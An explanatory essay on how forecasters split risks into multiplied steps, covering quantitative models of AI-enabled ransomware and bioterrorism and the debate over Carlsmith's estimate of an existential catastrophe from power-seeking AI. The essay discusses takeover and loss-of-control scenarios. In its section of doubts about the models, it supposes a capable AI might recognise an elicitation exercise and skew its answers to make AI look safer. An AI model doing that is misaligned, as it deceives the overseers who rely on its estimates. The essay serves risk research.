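Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the last six quantities, which are in the millions or billions. It worsened the estimates for three of the first four, which are much smaller. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that decomposition helps when a quantity is both extreme and very uncertain, and that it is risky otherwise. They found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed two earlier studies. In one of them, the typical error ratio fell from 99 to 3 for six extreme quantities but rose from 1.8 to 2.3 for five ordinary ones.

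They report a roughly twentyfold gain for the six extreme quantities in their own experiment, but this is an overstatement because they subtracted one error ratio from the other instead of dividing. Dividing gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The improvements for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance, but those for land area, car accidents and wheat were much too large for that.

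Decomposition failed worst on the question about Argentine immigration. The calculation included the population of the United States, which the researchers had assumed people would know, but the median answer was off by a factor of about two. People also disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the total, and their errors were not independent. Decomposition had replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones, and multiplying the answers compounded the errors.

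Simple arithmetic explains why the results varied so much. Suppose an estimate is made by multiplying three parts, and people typically get each part wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out and the estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about two. If the errors are all in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 3.4. Both are much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 50, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of 1.5.

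Decomposition did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who used decomposition expected 33% to be that close, but only 9% were.

Later research looked at other ways of dividing a forecast. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, considered trends that different causes push in opposite directions. For example, more driving raises road deaths and safer cars lower them, so a forecaster might predict the distance driven and the deaths per kilometre separately. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examined forecasts that average over scenarios, such as the expected deaths if peace talks succeed and if they fail, weighted by the chance of each. It treats the number of scenarios as a choice that affects precision.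 More scenarios can add information, but each one requires another estimate that could be wrong.

These experiments tested factual quantities that the researchers could look up. The probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain enough to meet MacGregor and Armstrong's first condition, but it may not be extreme in their sense, which they tested only with large numbers. People might not make the same kind of mistake when they directly guess a probability like Carlsmith's 5% as when they guess a quantity in the billions.

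### The conditions that made splitting useful

Splitting worked best when forecasters had data for each part. It could help with coups if attempts and successes each had a usable record, but it hurt PITF's estimates when it left too few onsets in each group. AI risk models only partly meet this condition. Researchers can measure what AI systems can do and what they cost to build, which bears on Carlsmith's first premise, and tests of dangerous behaviour bear on the third. They have no comparable record for the fifth premise, that the problem grows until humanity permanently loses power.

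Splitting also helped when the parts had different causes. Separating vulnerability from timing makes sense because vulnerability depends on slow-changing factors such as income, and timing depends on fast-changing ones such as protests. AI risk models meet this condition fairly well. Whether anyone can build a power-seeking system depends largely on research and computing costs, while whether companies use it depends more on profits and laws. But some causes affect several steps. Competent regulators, for instance, could make both a first disaster and its spread less likely. The chain rule still works if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

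Finally, forecasters needed to be able to check the combined estimate against the actual outcome. Goldstone and colleagues could reject more complicated models because they could count the errors, and MacGregor and Armstrong found the failure on Argentine immigration because they knew the correct answer. AI risk models don't meet this condition at all.

When there are no outcomes to check estimates against, the amount of disagreement between people can serve as a partial substitute. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest using whichever method produces less disagreement, guessing the total directly or building it from parts. For the wheat harvest, the 75th percentile of the direct guesses was about 2,000 times the 25th percentile, compared with about eight times for the decomposed estimates. In their experiment, this rule would have picked the more accurate method for nine of the ten quantities.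 The exception was car accidents, where people disagreed more after decomposition even though their answers were far more accurate.

An AI risk modeller could apply the same rule by asking one group for the total risk and another for the probability of each step. The rule might work less well for AI, because people who have read the same arguments could agree closely and still be wrong. But if the totals calculated from the steps varied more than the direct estimates, there would be good reason to doubt that the split had made the question easier.

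## How do quantitative AI risk models estimate and combine their parts?

The most detailed quantitative models of AI risk cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a successful attempt does. Some of these numbers come from data on crime, education or past epidemics, but most are expert judgements. The results often span a factor of 100 or more. Recent work on loss of control has produced scores and ratings instead of probabilities.

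### A ransomware attack in nine steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the same formula for each:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

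One model covers ransomware attacks on smaller firms by skilled criminal groups, who steal a firm's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without AI. They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that two preparatory steps always succeed. The table shows the other nine.

| Step | Best guess, given success so far | 5th to 95th percentile | Running product |
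|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through an internet-facing system | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% | 17.9% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 11.6% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% | 75–95% | 10.4% |
| Keep a channel open for commands | 90% | 80–100% | 9.4% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% | 8.0% |
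| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% | 6.4% |

The model assumes ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year. At a success rate of 6.4%, their 2,000 attempts lead to 128 successful attacks. Recovery costs the victim about $650,000. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. The total loss is roughly $0.8 million per successful attack, or $102 million a year.

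The damage figures come mainly from company surveys by the security firm Sophos. The estimates for the steps of an attack have weaker support. For running malicious code, Murray and colleagues cite evidence that about half of companies had advanced detection tools, consider how attackers evade such tools, and settle on a 50% chance of success. This is a judgement informed by data rather than a count of how often attackers succeed. Such counts are rare because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

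Murray and colleagues compared their result with real payments. Their model implies that each ten-person group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 people they assume are in this business would collect about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis reported $813 million for 2024. The comparison is a useful check on the overall scale, but it can't confirm the individual steps, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would bring in the same income.

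### How benchmark scores become probabilities

To add AI to such a model, someone has to estimate how much an AI system with certain abilities would help an attacker. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for a single step, creating and deploying malware. They showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve each one. For each task, the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

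Professional forecasters supplied the baseline, a 25% chance without AI. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what was asked, but the rest still disagreed widely.

For the full ransomware model, nine experts each made 50 estimates, covering ten uncertain quantities at five levels of AI ability. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates privately, discuss their reasons and then revise privately. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

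This takes weeks or months, so SaferAI used human experts for only one of the nine models. For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware model, which has both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts did estimate much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

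The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found the same pattern on a broader question. The language models' answers averaged 10.2% with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 points among 1,321 AI researchers. Because language models learn from similar text, a risk model that treats them as independent experts will probably give too narrow a range.

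### Steps that depend on one another

The experts estimated each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, as the chain rule requires. Murray and colleagues combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the ones it affects. In the ransomware network, arrows run from the AI system's benchmark scores to the steps, so a more capable system can make several steps easier at once.

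The network treats each step as either a success or a failure, so an attacker who breaks in noisily has the same chance at the next step as one who breaks in unnoticed. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the dependence between every pair of parameters soon becomes impractical as parameters are added, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45.

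A different kind of Bayesian network, which includes defences as well as attacks, is designed to estimate the chance that AI-enabled cyberattacks cross a level of risk that regulators consider unacceptable. In such a network, a yes-or-no quantity that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their values. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

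### Multiplying best guesses and multiplying distributions

Multiplying the best guesses for each part gives a single total. Modellers use Monte Carlo simulation to see how uncertain that total is. A computer draws a value for each part from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of totals.

Suppose an event needs two steps, and experts think each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. If the two uncertainties are unrelated, there are four equally likely products: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. These also average 25%, so using the full distribution instead of the averages doesn't change the overall probability. But it does show a three-in-four chance that the risk is 9% or lower.

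The answer does change if the two probabilities are high or low together, perhaps because both depend on how capable AI becomes. The total is then either 1% or 81%, and the average is 41%. In general:

average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

The covariance measures how much the two move together. Here it is 0.16, the difference between 41% and 25%. A modeller who multiplies the averages without adding a positive covariance will underestimate the risk.

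Best guesses cause another problem when they aren't averages. SaferAI asked for the most likely value, which can be far from the average when the distribution is lopsided. In the simulated experts' estimates for the best AI of October 2025, the most likely values of the nine ransomware steps multiply to 11%. But the most common overall success rate in 100,000 simulated draws was 1.6%, with 90% of draws between 0.4% and 15%. Several steps had long tails of low values. For running malicious code, for example, the most likely value was 61% but the 5th percentile was 10%.

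The total damage in this simulation ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, and its most common value was $103 million. The similarity to the $102 million calculated without AI doesn't mean that AI made no difference, because the $102 million is a product of single best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution.

The shape of the ranges affected SaferAI's main finding. AI increased the average damage in seven of the nine models but reduced it in the models of state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might slow or mislead these attackers. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the ones used without AI, which Murray and colleagues think lowered the averages further.

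Others have used probability distributions to express the uncertainty in estimates like Carlsmith's. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* rebuilt Carlsmith's steps this way in Analytica, a modelling program. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's essay for a forecasting contest, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and found that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

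That 1.6% is a geometric mean, which very small values pull down sharply. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the overall probability is about 15%, but the geometric mean is 1.7%. According to a reader's comment on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay's distribution gives a 33.2% chance that the risk is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%. The chance of a risk above 35% alone adds at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability (0.076 × 0.35), so 1.6% is too low to bet on. *Dissolving AI Risk* concedes that using the figure for betting is open to argument. The essay does show how a fairly high average risk can come from a minority of pessimistic combinations.

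### Two estimates of biological risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The report, published by the research organisation GovAI, multiplies six parts:

expected deaths = people with the training and money × laboratory success rate × operational success rate × share who try in a year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

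Two of the six parts are based on good data. Righetti extrapolated the number of people from US education and wealth statistics, and based the number of deaths on the record of natural epidemics. The other four are judgements based on past terrorist plots, comparisons with other activities, interviews and a survey. Righetti estimated the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying rough figures of 40%, 50% and 80%, then rounding the result from 16% to 20%. The rounding raises the final risk by a quarter, which is small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about how many people would try.

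The model divides people into three groups by education to allow for some dependence between the chance of trying and the chance of succeeding. The most highly trained group has both a higher success rate and a higher estimated chance of trying. A single average for everyone would miss that link and produce a lower risk estimate.

After 100,000 simulations, the estimated yearly risk without AI assistance was 0.15% (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%). Righetti then considered future AI that would enable an extra 10% of science graduates to succeed at a laboratory task in a trial, and would also help with planning. Without new safeguards, the estimated risk rose to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). The number of capable people rose elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, mainly because most of the newly capable people were in groups Righetti considered less likely to try. Six subject experts and five skilled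 forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, whose median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the total risk directly, as the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

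The direct estimate rose fivefold and Righetti's rose sevenfold, but this agreement is only weak evidence that either number is right. The two studies are not independent, because Righetti used survey answers from the same experts and forecasters for several parts of the decomposed model. They also cover different events, since the institute's question includes attacks by larger groups and has a higher death threshold.

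### Bands, scores and ratings

Some researchers avoid exact probabilities because they have so little data. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) adapts methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors look systematically for ways an AI system could cause harm, place the likelihood and severity of each in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. They then enter the results in a report card for the system.

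Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula this framework suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

When the evidence is thin, bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 6.4%, but multiplying even a few of them makes the result vague. If each of the three bands covered a factor of ten, their product would span a factor of 1,000.

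*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores an AI model's behaviour on several factors and multiplies the scores to measure how close the model is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. In simulated long-running tasks, models with higher combined scores failed more often. The correlation was 0.57, so the combined score accounts for about a third of the variation in failures (0.57² = 0.32). The combined score isn't a probability, so a model with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

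*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates how well existing studies measure the abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, and how likely their results are to hold outside the laboratory. It doesn't calculate a numerical estimate. It finds only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios so far, but attributes this to immature testing methods and warns against concluding that the risk is low.

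### How the models compare

| Model | Parts | Parts based mainly on observed frequencies or amounts | How it treats dependence | Check on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, ransomware | Nine uncertain steps and three quantities | One of 12 (damage) | Each step assumes the previous one succeeded; benchmark scores affect several steps | Rough comparison with worldwide ransom payments, without AI |
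| Righetti, bioterrorism | Six | Two of six | Separate rates for three groups of people | Reviewers' own estimates |
| Forecasting Research Institute | One direct estimate | None | Forecasts for stated AI abilities | None yet; the forecasts are for 2028 |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Three for each scenario | Varies by scenario | Later parts assume the earlier ones | No catastrophe to compare with |
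| *A Behavioural Framework* | Several scores | All from tests, none from real-world use | Multiplies the scores | Correlation of 0.57 with simulated failures |

None of these checks compares a predicted probability of AI-caused harm with how often that harm occurred. The ransomware comparison comes closest, but it concerns attacks carried out without AI.

### What such models are good for

Murray and colleagues hope that publishing detailed numbers will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Righetti's model serves this purpose fairly well. Its wide range comes mostly from uncertainty about how many highly trained people would try to cause an epidemic and how deadly the worst epidemics could be. Better laboratory tests of AI would not resolve either uncertainty.

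The models can also show where AI would help attackers most. In the ransomware example, the total risk would double if AI made the attacker certain to succeed at running malicious code, but would rise only 11% if AI made the attacker certain to succeed at sending commands. To choose a safeguard, a defender also needs to know which step is easiest and cheapest to block, because halving the attacker's chance of success at any one step halves the total risk.

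A study can test safeguards without splitting the risk into steps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants judged that two sets of measures would together bring the risk back close to its original level. One was to keep the most advanced AI models proprietary and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards. The other was to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

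Regulators and companies also want numbers they can compare with a limit. Righetti notes that 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, valued at about $8.75 million each, come to roughly $100 billion, which OpenAI's safety framework counts as severe harm. But the reviewers' median estimates imply about 6,000 extra deaths, or $53 billion. The same model could therefore put the same AI system above or below the limit, depending on whose estimates it used.

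### Doubts about the models

SaferAI's researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They leave improvements in defence out of their models and assume attackers can get past any safeguards on the AI, both of which probably make the estimated risk too high. But the models cover only some kinds of attack, and none that are entirely new, which makes the total too low. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models may in effect give lower bounds for this reason. People can use a lower bound to help decide which danger to address first, but not to show that a system is safe.

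They also report that experts at their workshop doubted whether more detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data. Extra detail may create a "false sense of accuracy". Using language models as experts also risks circularity, because the systems supplying the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable system might recognise the purpose of the exercise and give answers that make AI look safer.

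The structure of a model can bias it too. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, people who discussed its version of Carlsmith's model thought the structure leaned towards optimism, because a catastrophe requires every step to go wrong. They also recommended giving outside evidence, such as market interest rates, as much weight as the model's result. If the model gave 10% and the outside evidence suggested 1%, equal weighting would give 5.5%, so the choice of weights could matter more than refining any single step.

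*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that governments need to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on openly released AI models, with reasons that people who doubt existential risk forecasts could accept. It does not object to these forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions. The objection is strong against a policy that depends on one estimate of human extinction, but weaker against the ransomware model, because critics can dispute that model's numbers using company surveys and ransom payments.

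## What errors arise when component probabilities are multiplied?

Multiplying component probabilities is valid, but it can turn small errors in the steps into a large error in the total. The total will be too low if people avoid giving any step a high probability, treat related steps as independent, or leave out other routes to the same catastrophe. Critics have found all of these problems in Carlsmith's estimate, and one critic put the risk at 77% instead of Carlsmith's 5%. Asking better questions can reduce most of these errors, but any that remain will still multiply.

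### Shading every step down

Suppose an event requires six steps, each with a true probability of 95%. The event's probability is then 74%. An analyst who worries about sounding overconfident might give each step 80% instead, which lowers the estimate to 26%. The more steps an event requires, the closer to 100% each step's probability must be to produce the same overall probability. If an event with a 90% chance requires 24 steps, their probabilities have to average 99.6%, and an analyst who gave each step 95% would estimate the event's probability at only 29%.

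AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). A person commits it by listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a small number. Yudkowsky blames three habits: people don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the outcome, and they prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. A motivated sceptic can also keep adding stages to shrink the product.

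Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about a 2% chance of winning. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%.

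Trump won the nomination, but one surprising outcome doesn't prove that Silver's 2% estimate was unreasonable in August. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, concedes this and criticises only his figures for the later stages. Correcting those figures would have raised the estimate modestly, to 4.6%, based on a 50% chance of passing each of the first four stages and a 74% chance of then passing the last two.

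A preference for moderate numbers can also make the product too high. If three steps each have a true probability of 1%, the product is one in a million, but someone who assigns each step 10% will get one in a thousand. This preference makes the product too low only when the true probabilities are mostly higher than the ones people choose.

### Steps with a common cause

If two steps each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If the second has a 50% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 5%.

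A common cause can matter far more over six steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments are bad at regulating AI. Each step towards a catastrophe has an 80% chance if they are bad at it and a 20% chance if they are good. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct probability of all six steps is 13%, the average of 26% if governments are bad at regulation and almost zero if they are good.

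| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability, given all earlier steps | 50% | 68% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The probabilities rise because each step that happens is further evidence that governments are bad at regulation. An analyst who keeps answering 50% is ignoring that evidence.

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had multiplied about 30 probabilities, and the early ones implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that if they did go well, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful industry, which would make revival more likely too. Kaufman's response, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), accepts that Yudkowsky had described a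 way to get a model wrong. Other commenters saw no obvious sign of the three mistakes in Kaufman's estimate.

Nate Soares made the same argument about Carlsmith's premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He says a world where the first few premises have come true probably contains some force that makes the rest likely, so the later probabilities should be very high.

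In replies published with the comments, Carlsmith accepted only part of this. Carlsmith saw no obvious common cause linking how soon advanced AI arrives, how hard it is to make safe and how well people respond. The best candidate was that early premises coming true would be evidence that pessimists like Yudkowsky understand AI better than others do. But Carlsmith agreed that, given a trillion dollars of damage, humanity might be more likely to lose power than the original 40% for the fifth premise. Raising that figure to 60% would bring the total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

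Carlsmith is right to ask for a specific common cause, since the steps in a list can really be separate obstacles. The fourth and fifth premises do seem to share a cause, the competence of regulators.

### How errors compound

Suppose an unbiased analyst multiplies six probability estimates, each typically off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 5.5 (2^√6, because the logarithms of the errors add). If all six errors are in the same direction, the product is typically off by a factor of 64 (2⁶).

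If an estimate of 5% has a typical independent error of this size, the true risk could be 0.9% or 27%. An error by the factor of 64 could only make the estimate too high, since 64 times 5% is more than 100%. The probabilities of most of Carlsmith's premises couldn't double either, because they are already above 50%.

When one person answers every question, the answers are likely to share errors because the same general outlook can influence all of them. Ten earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave probabilities for both the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, and the fifth, that the damage grows until humanity loses power. The median for the fifth premise was 80% among the five reviewers who gave the highest probabilities for the third, and 30% among the other five. Some of these outlooks may be correct, but a reviewer whose outlook is wrong will probably err in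 the same direction on several premises.

### Routes outside the list

Carlsmith gives two examples of how a catastrophe could happen outside the six premises. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or accidentally release one that didn't look attractive to use.

In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith argues that almost any story of AI taking power includes the first premise, that such systems are feasible, and the last three, which describe the damage and the loss of control. He considers the second and third easier to bypass, because a catastrophe could happen without strong incentives or through carelessness with a problem that wasn't hard.

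The third premise leaves more room for such scenarios. Carlsmith's figures give a 31% chance that the first two premises are true and the third is false (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60). If people still had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in those worlds, the overall risk would rise by 1.6 percentage points, which fits Carlsmith's rough allowance of a point or two. A 20% chance would add 6.2 points and more than double the original estimate.

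Listing more routes creates the opposite danger of overestimating the total, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* notes. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance of at least one is 9.6%. If an analyst instead assigns 5% to each because it seems modest, the total becomes 40%.

### The superforecasters' six answers

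Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In September 2022, 21 of them answered a set of questions individually. They then discussed the questions, more superforecasters joined, and the group made its final updates in May 2023. The table compares the final medians with Carlsmith's original figures.

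| Premise, in brief | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters' median | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power-seeking systems are feasible | 0.65 | 65% | 0.80 | 80% |
| 2. Incentives to build them are strong | 0.80 | 52% | 0.90 | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 0.40 | 20.8% | 0.58 | 41.8% |
| 4. Some cause about $1 trillion of damage or more | 0.65 | 13.5% | 0.25 | 10.4% |
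| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 5.4% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% | 0.40 | 0.2% |

The product of the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises was twice Carlsmith's. The largest disagreement was about the fifth premise, which the superforecasters thought eight times less likely than Carlsmith did. Carlsmith sees the sixth premise largely as a question of ethics rather than forecasting. If that premise were assigned 95%, the superforecasters' overall product would be 0.5%.

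When the group estimated the chance that all six premises were true, the median was 1%, five times the product of the separate medians. Each separate median can come from a different person, so their product may not match anyone's view. The gap therefore may not show that splitting the question lowered the answer.

Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, and the median of those is 9%.

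In the first round, the product of the separate medians (0.9%) was instead higher than the median overall estimate (0.3%). The superforecasters' medians therefore don't show that multiplication gives answers that are too low.

In the first round, most people's overall estimates were close to the product of their own six probabilities. But one superforecaster gave an overall estimate of 15% when the product was 0.4%, and another gave 5% when the product was 0.007%. They may have included routes outside the six premises, or their answers may have been inconsistent. For these two people, the choice between multiplying probabilities and estimating the overall risk directly mattered more than almost any argument about AI could.

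The superforecasters also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. They gave it a 40% chance of existing by 2070. If it did, they saw a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200.

The 6% can't be compared directly with the 1%. It covers the period to 2200 instead of 2070, and it assumes that AGI arrives, whereas the 1% includes the chance that nobody can build the systems Carlsmith describes. The 6% also covers any loss of control, including scenarios outside the six premises.

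Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200, but the dates, scenarios and systems still differ. The group gave Carlsmith's systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice its figure for AGI. A forecaster could therefore believe all these numbers without contradiction.

Carlsmith became somewhat less confident after the review but did not move his estimates far towards the superforecasters' figures. Their written arguments mostly did not persuade him, and their record on such long-term questions is much less established than on short-term ones.

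### How Soares reached 77%

Soares used a three-premise version from the appendix to Carlsmith's report. This version combines the questions about incentives and safety, and treats everything from the first harm to the final catastrophe as one step.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 35% | 95% |
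| Unsafe systems in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Soares argued that Carlsmith's 5% might mostly come from the method of multiplying step probabilities. If people give every step about 50%, six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's answer falls between the two.

Carlsmith's six probabilities run from 40% to 95%, not 50% each. The forecaster Eli Lifland used the same six premises and got 30%, so the structure doesn't force a low answer.

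Soares also tried the six-premise version, choosing numbers quickly, and got 69%. Soares took the eight-point drop from 77% as a sign of the fallacy. That may well be right, but the drop is much smaller than the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Most of that gap comes from the last step, where Soares's probability is nearly five times Carlsmith's.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree there about AI and governments, not arithmetic. Soares thinks an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, so people would get few warnings. He also expects people to waste any warnings they get, citing the failure to ban risky virus research after the COVID-19 pandemic. Carlsmith thinks an AI disaster that killed 50 million people would provoke research bans and intense international cooperation.

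### Estimating survival instead of catastrophe

Carlsmith had also restated the argument in terms of survival. In the three-premise version, humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is about 95%. Soares objected that this is the same calculation with the answer subtracted from 100%, so any bias in the original remains.

Soares suggested testing the estimate by listing what humanity needs in order to survive. An invented example has three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take it seriously. Multiplying their probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Each number seems moderate, but the implied risk is now 77.5%.

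Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. For example, a less competent research community could still solve an easy problem. If people survived in 40% of the worlds where at least one condition failed, the chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to 53.5%. Leaving out routes to an outcome can therefore make its estimated probability too low, whether the outcome is survival or catastrophe.

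Lifland also objected to the framing of Carlsmith's premises, which encourage readers to ask whether a particular system, or group of systems, will take power. Lifland thinks readers should ask how humanity could reach a stable position in which nobody will release a system that would take power. Similarly, board game players often aim for a position from which they are likely to win, instead of only trying not to lose on the next turn.

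If 20 developers each independently have a 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A reader who pictures a single developer might estimate a much lower probability. The chain rule can account for many developers because Carlsmith's fourth premise refers to "some" systems, but a reader can easily forget how many there might be.

Carlsmith agreed that safety depends on reaching a state where nobody releases such a system, but thought asking about good outcomes more broadly would bring in too many other subjects, such as misuse and risks unrelated to AI. Estimating both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of reaching a specific safe state would address most of Lifland's concern without requiring forecasts of those other subjects.

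### Why a single guess can be too high

Avoiding multiplication also carries a risk of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. For instance, "a disputed election leads to protests, and the army then seizes power" can't be more likely than "the army seizes power", because it covers only some of the ways an army could seize power. It may still sound more likely because it explains how the coup happens.

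Carlsmith's main defence of splitting an argument into premises is that people who judge it as a whole, or with very few premises, may not notice how many things it assumes. In the replies to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of someone winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Anyone judging that prediction should consider its parts separately. Carlsmith thinks the number of premises should match the number of substantially separate things an argument requires.

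Carlsmith wrote the three-premise version partly in response to the worry about having too many steps. Merging the premises gave about the same total, but Carlsmith deliberately kept the versions consistent and admits to being used to thinking in terms of the original six, so the match doesn't show whether the number of steps made a difference. A fair comparison would need people who had seen only one version.

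*Multiple stage fallacy* adds that knowing about the conjunction fallacy can make a multiplied estimate more persuasive than it should be. Both fallacies are real, but people who have learned to distrust detailed stories may see every extra step in an estimate as a sign of rigour.

### A dispute over a 2.6% estimate

The same disagreement came up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it, listed five ways humanity might avoid disaster, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed.

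| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Running risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
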